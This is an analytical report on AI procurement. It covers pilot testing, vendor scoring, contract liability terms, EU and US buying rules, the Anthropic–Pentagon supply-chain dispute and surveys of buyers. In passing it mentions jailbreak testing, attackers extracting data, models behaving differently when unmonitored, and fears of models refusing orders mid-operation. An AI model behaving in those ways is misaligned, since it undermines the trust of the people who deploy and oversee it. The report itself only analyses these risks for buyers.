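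The pilot is the bank's best chance to observe the product itself. Staff might ask the chatbot real questions about loans and fees for a month and rate the answers. This will show whether it is useful and reveal common errors, but staff can easily miss rare ones. If 500 test conversations produce no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At 10,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to 60 serious failures. The estimate also assumes that later users behave like the bank's staff. Attackers won't, so the actual number could be higher.

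Customers may need the vendor's permission to simulate attacks on a model. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibited customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". On a plain reading, this covers jailbreaking the model, even as a test. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests but forbids them to let a third party run them. Customers can publish the results only if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own public products in return.

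Attacking the bank's chatbot may or may not count as running a benchmark, so the bank should get Google's answer in writing before it hires a security firm to do it. Google could probably do without the restriction. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, which cover a version that customers run without an internet connection, contain no general ban on testing by third parties.

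### How the weights pick the winner

After the pilot, a committee scores the remaining vendors. In this invented example, two vendors are equally capable and offer equally good value, but vendor A has better paperwork and vendor B's system behaved better in tests.

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40% | 7 | 7 |
| Price | 25% | 7 | 7 |
| Compliance documents | 25% | 10 | 6 |
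| Tested behaviour | 10% | 3 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.35** | **6.95** |

The committee multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Vendor A gets 2.80 + 1.75 + 2.50 + 0.30 = 7.35, and vendor B gets 2.80 + 1.75 + 1.50 + 0.90 = 6.95, so A wins. If the committee swaps the last two weights, B wins 7.40 to 6.30 with the same scores.

The committee prefers the better-behaved product once tested behaviour counts for more than 14% of the total, which is less than half of the 35 percentage points that documents and tested behaviour share. If tested behaviour gets *w* of those points, A leads by 4 × (35 − *w*)/100 on documents and trails by 6 × *w*/100 on behaviour. Its net lead is therefore (140 − 10*w*)/100, which falls to zero when *w* is 14.

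Vendors can also use the weights to decide where to spend money. Under the original weights, an extra point for documents adds 0.25 to the total, while an extra point for behaviour adds only 0.10. B would still lose, with 7.05, if its model scored perfectly in the tests, but it would win, with 7.45, if it kept the same model and raised its documents score from 6 to 8.

Committees have reasons to favour documents over behaviour scores. Anyone can check whether a certificate exists, and a manager can point to it if something goes wrong, whereas a behaviour score depends on who designed the test. If the bank tried only 20 attacks, the difference between a 3 and a 9 might partly reflect which 20 it picked. This is a better reason to run more attacks than to give the results little weight, because a certificate for the vendor's procedures does not show how the model responds to attacks.

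The committee could instead make the documents the bank legally needs an entry requirement and give no points for any beyond those. If both vendors meet the requirement and the 25 points move to tested behaviour, B wins by 7.70 to 5.60. The committee could also set a minimum score of, say, 5 for behaviour, which would rule A out however cheap or capable it was.

### Who shapes the criteria

Much of what a committee asks for comes from outside the company. Regulators have the most direct influence, because they give buyers duties they can meet only with a vendor's help. Some of the EU AI Act's rules work this way. If a European bank uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, the Act classifies the system as high-risk. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must tell the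 bank how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. If the provider built the system with another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A bank that signs a three-year contract today still has reason to ask for the documents, since the contract will run well past that date. The chatbot that answers questions about fees would probably not count as high-risk, and the main requirement for it is that people know they are talking to a machine.

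Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks and report on that work to the EU's AI Office, but these rules give customers no right to see the results.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect the supplier. US supervisors give banks less direction. They left generative AI out of their new guidance on model risk, but had told banks in 2023 that using an outside supplier does not reduce a bank's own responsibility.

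Buyers often use standards to decide what to ask vendors, and vendors help write those standards. Employees of AI companies sit on the committees behind ISO/IEC 42001 and on JTC 21, the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act. Once the EU formally adopts one of JTC 21's standards, regulators will presume that a company that follows it meets the matching legal duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that just over half of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The committees need people who have built AI systems to write good standards, but those people's employers benefit from a standard that their existing procedures already meet.

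Vendors also advise buyers directly, as Fin does when it recommends AIUC-1. OpenAI's 2025 guide *AI in the Enterprise* is more useful, because it tells companies to start by testing models on their own work. It cites the bank Morgan Stanley, which measured the quality of translations and summaries and compared the model's answers with those of its expert advisers. These tests all measure usefulness, so a buyer that copied them would have no results on how the model behaves when attacked.

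### What the vendor puts in writing

Anthropic's old sales sheet promised fewer PR crises, less downtime and lower chances of regulatory fines. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the current standard contract for businesses, cover the same three problems very differently:

- A PR crisis mainly costs a company its good name, and Anthropic excludes liability for lost goodwill.
- Anthropic provides the service "as available", does not promise that it will be uninterrupted, and accepts no liability for the consequences if it suspends a customer's access.
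- Each side must obey the laws that apply to it. A bank that broke banking rules by relying on Claude would normally have to pay its own fine.

Anthropic also makes customers responsible for deciding whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should check it. Customers must warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. The same terms help Anthropic gather material for customer stories, because customers agree to consider in good faith any request for a quotation from one of their executives about why they use the service.

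The other two developers' terms are similar on the main points. OpenAI replaced its 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reports that the new agreement limits what a customer can recover to the fees of the past twelve months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. It also reports that Google Cloud's October 2026 terms disclaim all warranties as far as the law allows.

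| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty on how the model behaves | None | None (the 2025 agreement promised only that the service would match its documentation) | None |
| Usual limit on what the vendor pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, and never more than $25,000 for previews |
| Lawsuits by third parties that the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

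Suppose the bank pays a vendor $200,000 a year for the chatbot, and a failure costs the bank $5 million. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to twelve months' fees, the bank could recover at most $200,000, or 4% of its loss. It would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, and a vendor that sells its product "as is" has made few promises. If the vendor pays a developer $50,000 a year for the underlying model under the same kind of clause, it could recover at most $50,000 from the developer and would have to pay the other $150,000 itself.

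The liability caps have exceptions, which a lawyer should compare. In 2025 OpenAI removed its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's contract exempts only its duty to defend customers in intellectual property lawsuits, and it explicitly applies the cap to negligence. Courts may refuse to enforce such a cap in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, even if the contract makes no exception for it.

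The gap between marketing and contract is widest for the products that do the most. OpenAI sells versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and financial services. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, clinicians must not rely "primarily or solely" on the healthcare version, and the financial version is for information only. Customers are also responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, and for setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions. Google made a comparable change in October 2026, extending its use restrictions to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. If a customer's agent breaks those restrictions and a third party sues, the customer may have to cover Google's costs.

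Disclaimers of this kind are poor evidence that a vendor is hiding something, because most companies use them. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) counts similar clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms ConductAtlas tracks (83%), including Netflix. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. Stanford's legal technology centre published those figures in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI are fairer than most by that measure, since their caps protect both sides.

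### Why vendors will insure copyright but not behaviour

Google Cloud explains in the terms for its air-gapped product that generative AI services "use emerging technology", may produce inaccurate or offensive output, and are not meant to fulfil a customer's legal obligations. Anthropic likewise warns that factual statements in its models' output may be false, incomplete or out of date. These warnings are honest, and a buyer should give them at least as much weight as the companies' marketing.

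Vendors can also argue that they do not control how customers use a model. For example, a developer should not have to pay for errors caused by an outdated fee sheet in a bank's files. A general promise that the model will behave well would make the vendor liable for its customers' mistakes.

Vendors face the same difficulty with copyright, because a customer can ask a model to reproduce a novel as easily as it can supply the wrong fee sheet. They have still found a way to offer protection. In the second half of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced that they would defend business customers against copyright claims. Google Cloud advertises protection covering claims over both its training data and the customer's output, provided the customer follows responsible practices. It limits this protection to listed services and, for models, to generally available versions. OpenAI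 withdraws its protection from customers who ignored or switched off its safety features, or who should have known that the output was infringing.

A vendor could attach similar conditions to a promise about how its chatbot behaves. It might cover the customer's losses if an attacker extracts data from the chatbot, as long as the customer left the filters on and used a supported version. Such a guarantee would also be a useful signal in Spence's sense, since a careless vendor would expect to pay out more often than a careful one.

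Still, a serious objection is that one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers in the same week. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst cases. Copyright claims can also arrive together, since every customer uses a model trained on the same data, so the two risks differ only in degree. But the chance of so many claims at once does explain why a vendor would refuse an unlimited guarantee. A guarantee capped at more than a year's fees would largely meet the objection.

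### Promises a buyer can get

Vendors are more willing to make promises about security than about how their models behave. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to follow a set of security measures and to give customers its latest independent audit reports once a year on request. It even accepted liability for indirect losses if it broke its security promise, although the overall cap on liability still applied. OpenAI knew roughly what it was promising because security has established standards and accountants who check whether companies meet them.

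European data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to allow audits of that handling, and all three developers have data processing addenda for business customers. The bank could use this audit right to find out who can open its transcripts, but not how often attacks on the model succeed.

Buyers with some bargaining power can ask for specific promises, which are easier to verify than a general promise of good behaviour. The bank could ask the vendor to name the model version it will supply, give notice before changing it, report relevant incidents within a fixed number of days, and let a security firm attack the chatbot. It could also attach the developer's system card to the contract. If the vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation, the parties should state whether the published test results count as documentation, to avoid a dispute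 after an incident.

The right to leave is probably worth more to the bank than a claim for damages. An earlier version of OpenAI's agreement let customers end it if an update materially reduced what the service could do, provided they gave notice within five business days, and ConductAtlas finds the same right in the 2026 version. The bank could ask for an equivalent right when an update makes the product less safe. It would rerun the attacks from its pilot after each update and could leave without penalty if the failure rate rose above an agreed level. Five business days would be too short to run these tests and give notice, so the bank should ask for a month.

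Large customers get better terms than the standard ones. In Google's terms for US government buyers, published by Carahsoft, Google warrants for 60 days that its services will perform substantially as its written materials describe. Smaller firms have less leverage, but they can compare vendors on these terms and include the results in their scores. In the invented example, a vendor willing to let outsiders test its product, and to let customers end their contracts if the results got worse, would deserve extra points for tested behaviour. The committee could award those points before the lawyers started work.

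## How governments set safety terms when they buy AI

A bank that dislikes a vendor's terms can do little except buy from someone else. A government writes many of its buying criteria into public rules, which every vendor can read and try to change. It can also punish a vendor far beyond the loss of one sale, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026 because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

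### What civilian agencies must ask for

US agencies buy AI under overlapping rules from the White House budget office and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. A separate programme, FedRAMP, approves the security of cloud services.

| Rule | In force | What it mainly requires of vendors | Who tests how the model behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
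| Budget office memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Since April 2025 | Limits on using government data, notice of new AI features | The agency, for high-impact uses |
| Budget office memorandum M-26-04 | December 2025 to December 2027 | Four kinds of document or service | Mostly the vendor |
| GSA's AI clause | Since October 2026 | Protection of government data, notice of weaker safeguards | The government, if it chooses to |
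| FedRAMP | Since 2011 | Proof of security controls | Nobody |

On 3 April 2025, the budget office issued memoranda M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Both replaced memoranda from the previous administration, according to the Department of Energy's (2026) guidance for its contracting staff. Under M-25-22, vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data unless the agency agrees.

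M-25-21 sets the main testing requirement. An agency must test an AI system before relying on it for a "high-impact" use, such as deciding who gets a benefit. If the agency cannot examine the model directly, it can ask the system questions and study the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data. The requirement depends on how the agency uses the system, so it does not cover a chatbot that summarizes meetings. Senior officials can also waive the requirement.

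The December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". In it the budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
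- a system card, or a similar document on the model or its data
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

Any vendor that already sells to large businesses probably has all four. An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the model's standing instructions are, what its filters block, and how it did in the vendor's own bias tests. But Vought wants these extra questions to stay close to the two principles. A vendor could answer all of them without giving any evidence of whether the model leaks data when attacked or behaves differently when unmonitored.

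Agencies can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

FedRAMP is the hardest of these requirements for most vendors to meet but, like SOC 2, it covers security and not the content of a model's answers. Claude received approval at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025.

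### How GSA's clause changed

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connected the timing to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". In the draft, GSA asked for a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and wanted to stop models from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies.

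The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the government could test models against benchmarks it kept secret. Vendors cannot train their models to pass secret tests, but a vendor that fails one has no way to check whether it was fair. Baker Botts also worried that officials might treat a company's checks for demographic bias, which some state laws increasingly require, as forbidden ideology.

By June, GSA had dropped the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia argued that duties should depend on who handles government data rather than who made the model, and GSA adopted much the same rule for subcontractors. Vendors also influence a bank's criteria, but with GSA's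 clause anyone can read what vendors asked for and compare it with what they got.

The final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports its main terms:

- The vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.
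- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The vendor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes it more biased or makes its answers worse.

The last of these is close to what the bank with the chatbot wanted from its vendor. It is useful, but an agency that asks a model 10,000 questions a day could receive 70,000 answers from a weakened version over seven days before it learns of the change. The vendor is also the first to judge whether a change is material.

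The right to test helps only if the government uses it, and GSA did not promise to test anything. It also did not define "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that the phrase could become code for refusing to work with a vendor over content officials dislike. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was more pleased, and thought GSA had cut most of the language on "unbiased AI" because nobody could make it work, technically or in a contract.

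GSA has more bargaining power than a bank, which mostly has to accept a developer's standard contract. GSA's clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). For now the clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and the agency still has to go through formal rulemaking to make it permanent.

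### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was at first satisfied with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

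Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the military. The policy for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, though it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the term to all vendors by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

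Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

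At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from its investors Amazon and Google, which both hold Pentagon contracts. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

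A supply-chain risk is normally something like a foreign manufacturer that might hide a back door in its equipment. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement or let it lapse. Notice & Comment, the blog of a Yale law journal, remarked that the Pentagon had instead used a rarely used law rather than ordinary procurement channels.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked one designation. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The final rulings split the same way.

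| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Evidence of a risk | Too little | "Ample support" |
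| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt and fair |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin wrote that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which officials finished after the government had taken two of the three actions the memo was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude, but government lawyers later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticized it in the press.

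Lin found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat, he had threatened to declare it essential to national security. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The government was still discussing sensitive work with Mythos when Lin ruled. She struck down the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

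The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority cited restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute between the two sides over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

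The difference in legal wording probably helps explain the split. A San Francisco company with a Top Secret clearance is certainly a "person" but is hard to call an "adversary". The judges also read some of the facts differently. Lin attributed Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, a problem Anthropic then helped fix. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the documents dated 3 March until 19 March, but the majority still considered the notice prompt.

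Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third appeals judge, dissented. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had made clear that she thought Hegseth had gone much too far.

The appeal ruling left Anthropic shut out of military work, but civilian agencies may still buy Claude. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on defence projects, though they may use it for other customers. It is less certain whether contractors may use Claude to write code for military systems. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation under review there did not forbid this, but Lin later struck that designation down. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was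 considering further review, which could include asking the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### Should a vendor limit lawful use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should rest with a president, whom voters can remove and courts and Congress can restrain, rather than with Amodei, whom nobody elected. If each of a dozen software suppliers could forbid the uses it disliked, commanders would have to plan operations around all the suppliers' policies, which the suppliers might reinterpret partway through. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over his department, and the appeals court agreed that balancing the risks of new technology is a job for "the President and the Secretary of War".

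The Pentagon also worried that a model that refuses an order during an operation could get soldiers killed. Katsas called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. One would expect any manufacturer to set this kind of limit. Although the Pentagon knows far more about weapons, Anthropic is well placed to set the limit because it trained and tested Claude and knows much more about how the model fails.

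Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a test for surveillance, because AI allows the government to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers never anticipated. That may well be true, but it is more a political judgment than a technical one, and a developer has no special authority to make it for the country. Like any business, though, a developer is free to decline a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

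The risk that the limits posed to military operations depends on whether they were only written into the contract or also trained into the model. Anthropic could neither watch the military's use of Claude nor intervene in it, so it could not use a clause in a usage policy to stop a drone in mid-flight. But training can make a model refuse requests, and Anthropic trains the military versions too. Its lack of a back door addresses the concern about sudden interference, but the next version could still refuse more than the last.

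The Pentagon could have dealt with that fear by testing each new version before installing it and keeping the old one until the new one passed. It would have to do much the same with any supplier, because other developers' models are also hard to predict. It could instead have bought from someone else, which Lin called its undisputed right. So there is a strong case for letting the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one for labelling the company a security risk.

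### A limit that attracts one buyer and loses another

Anthropic presents the same limits to other audiences as evidence of its character. It told the court that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic's refusal to remove them was the Pentagon's reason not to buy. But a hospital or a European bank has no use for autonomous weapons, so the restriction doesn't affect its work, and it suggests to such a buyer that the company will refuse a powerful customer.

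The logic of costly signals makes the refusal better evidence than any statement of principles. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Rolfes listed for Anthropic in June, but the company says the designation imposed as punishment has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth announced the threat three days before the deadline, so Anthropic knew when it refused that it might lose much more than one contract.

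Still, the signal shows only that Anthropic kept two specific limits when keeping them was expensive. It is not evidence that Claude resists attacks or gives accurate answers, which the bank cares about more. Nor would it reassure a buyer worried about being cut off by its supplier, who might see a company willing to walk away from the Pentagon as a risk.

### Grok

The US government does not seem to choose AI vendors mainly by how safely their models behave. In July 2025, six days after Grok published posts praising Hitler, xAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. In September, GSA agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency at 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

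Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's award, and the consumer group Public Citizen and more than 30 other organizations asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government. The groups argued that Grok failed the administration's own requirement that models be truthful and neutral. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials at GSA and other agencies also raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability.

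None of this stopped the sales. On 12 January 2026 Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. The same day, the British media regulator opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok had been producing sexualized images of real people. In February, xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work while Anthropic was refusing that standard.

Some facts count in the government's favour. xAI apologized for the July posts and blamed a change to the software around the model, so the fault may not have affected other versions. The public Grok on X also has different instructions and filters from one that an agency configures for its staff. The CDC's trouble with Claude showed that a public model can behave differently from the government version. Both purchases also came before the December 2025 memorandum, whose terms agencies must add to older contracts only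 where practicable, or at the latest before they extend them.

Still, those are reasons to test the government version and publish the results, and neither GSA nor the Pentagon included any when announcing the sales. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether Grok was safe enough. xAI had a worse record of public incidents than Anthropic but kept its military business by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic lost its military business by refusing them, even though it had a FedRAMP High approval and said it had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Other companies should not treat either decision as a judgment of how the models behave.

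### The European alternative

European public bodies can use model contract clauses, which a network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses are based on terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithms. One version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers other AI systems.

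Suppose a city buys a system that helps decide which benefit claims to investigate. Under the high-risk version, the city and the supplier first write down the system's intended purpose. They also agree on how accurate it must be and how staff will oversee it. The supplier must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make sure the system records what it does, and help the city explain a decision to the person affected. The city can also have an auditor check whether the supplier has done this.

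An agreed level of accuracy is easier to enforce than GSA's "reasonable efforts", because a test can show whether the system met it. But the two sides choose the level themselves, and a city without technical staff may accept whatever the supplier proposes. The clauses are also voluntary, and they leave liability to the main contract. A supplier could therefore promise 95% accuracy and still cap its liability for missing that figure at a year's fees.

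The European clauses also treat limits on use differently from Hegseth's order. The supplier's promises apply to the purpose in the contract, so a city that wants to use its benefits system to predict crime has to negotiate again. This limit protects both sides, because nobody has tested the system for the new purpose. It does not settle the Pentagon's dispute, though, since the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

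## Whether a safety reputation wins business

Anthropic has told investors that its focus on safety may attract enterprises, but has not said how many. A reputation for safety could help a vendor in three ways. A bank choosing a chatbot might treat safety as an entry condition, rejecting every vendor below some standard and giving the others no credit for exceeding it. It might use safety as a tie-breaker between products that are otherwise about equally good. Or it might value safety enough to pay a higher price or accept a weaker product.

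The return a developer gets from spending more on safety depends on how buyers treat it. If buyers only require a minimum standard, exceeding it wins no extra business. If they use safety to choose between similar products, exceeding the standard helps only when rivals are close on price and quality. If they will pay a premium for safety, it helps even when a rival is cheaper or better.

### What buyers say

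The most encouraging figure for a company that sells safety comes from a survey of 600 US IT decision-makers in *2024* (2024), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Organizations moving to a new language model most often cited security and safety as a reason (46%), ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

The lead is too small to mean much, since each percentage has a margin of error of about four points even if all 600 people answered the question. The four figures add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons and didn't have to choose between safety and price. The wording also matters, because only 1% of respondents in the same survey named price as a concern when choosing AI applications.

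The survey also combined "security and safety" in a single answer, so an executive worried about confidential files and one worried about deceptive models would both have chosen it. The first worry was probably much more common. Respondents blamed data privacy for 21% of their failed AI pilots. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in a result that favoured safety. Yet it attributed the rise in Anthropic's market share that year, from 12% to 24%, to some companies switching when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art.

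Menlo Ventures (2025) found something different when it surveyed about 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies in July 2025. It concluded that "performance drives decisions", and its account of their choices does not mention safety. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models, and only 11% had switched vendors. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were using the new Sonnet model.

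The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because people who build software with a model worry about different things than people who approve purchases. But if about one builder in nine changes vendors in a year, the reasons people give for changing explain only a small part of the market.

Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion after surveying executives at 100 of the world's largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) attributed Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models, and much of its growing share of spending to coding. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models. These findings are more believable because an OpenAI investor has little reason to overstate Claude's abilities, although the sample was not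 random.

Menlo's later reports also link market share to what models can do. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, attributed Anthropic's lead to coding, where they put its share at 54%. The newest report, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic takes 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to models, against 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. It sums up the market as "money follows capability", and its key findings do not mention safety. The survey behind the report covered nearly 400 US decision-makers in September 2026, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

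None of these investors published a ranking that listed safety separately, so safety could still count for something even if capability comes first.

### What buyers associate with Anthropic

The polling company Morning Consult came closer to separating the two in an undated brand study. It asked business and IT decision-makers which of eight AI brands they connected with each of 18 needs that might prompt a purchase. It then scored each brand by whether respondents linked it to a need more or less often than its size would predict.

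An invented example shows how such scores usually work. Suppose 500 people make 10,000 connections between brands and needs. Anthropic gets 2% of all connections, and 1,000 of the 10,000 concern auditing. Anthropic would be expected to get 2% of those 1,000, or 20, which is 4% of the people surveyed. If 50 people (10%) connect it with auditing, its score is 10 minus 4, or +6.

| Need | Business decision-makers | IT decision-makers |
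|---|---|---|
| Audit-ready governance | +6 | – |
| Enterprise-grade reliability | +3 | – |
| Trustworthy AI | −1 | +1 |
| Measurable value | −7 | −5 |

In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink describes trustworthy AI as the most important need in this market, the one most likely to make buyers think of a brand. Anthropic has spent years presenting itself as the trustworthy developer, but it scores close to zero on that need. Buyers do connect it with audits and governance, where Google and OpenAI both score below zero. Audits and governance mostly involve records and procedures, so the result fits the weight that purchasing committees give to documents.

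Anthropic's highest score was +11 among IT decision-makers, for "Stakeholder Alignment Engine", which means helping people inside a company agree about using AI. The term is unrelated to model alignment.

The −7 for measurable value is Anthropic's most damaging score, because buyers have to justify the cost. Pink, whose employer sells this kind of research, advises Anthropic to publish customer stories with figures. But the study does not link its scores to purchases. Half the respondents had never used Anthropic's products, so many of the scores reflect what people had heard about the company.

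### The Pentagon dispute as a natural experiment

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use looks like a good candidate for a natural experiment, in which researchers compare what happened before and after an outside event suddenly changed one thing. The refusal made the company's principles front-page news in late February 2026 without making Claude any better or worse.

Consumers reacted at once. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February, the day after the ban. US uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped 295% in a day, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude the following week.

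But Claude had made most of its climb before the ban. According to TechBriefly (2026), it was outside the top 100 at the end of January, sixth on the Wednesday before the ban and fourth on the Thursday. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* dates Claude's arrival in the top ten to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February, which mocked OpenAI's plan to show advertising in ChatGPT. The dispute was already public in the last days before the ban, so it may explain part of the late climb, but it cannot explain the jump after the Super Bowl.

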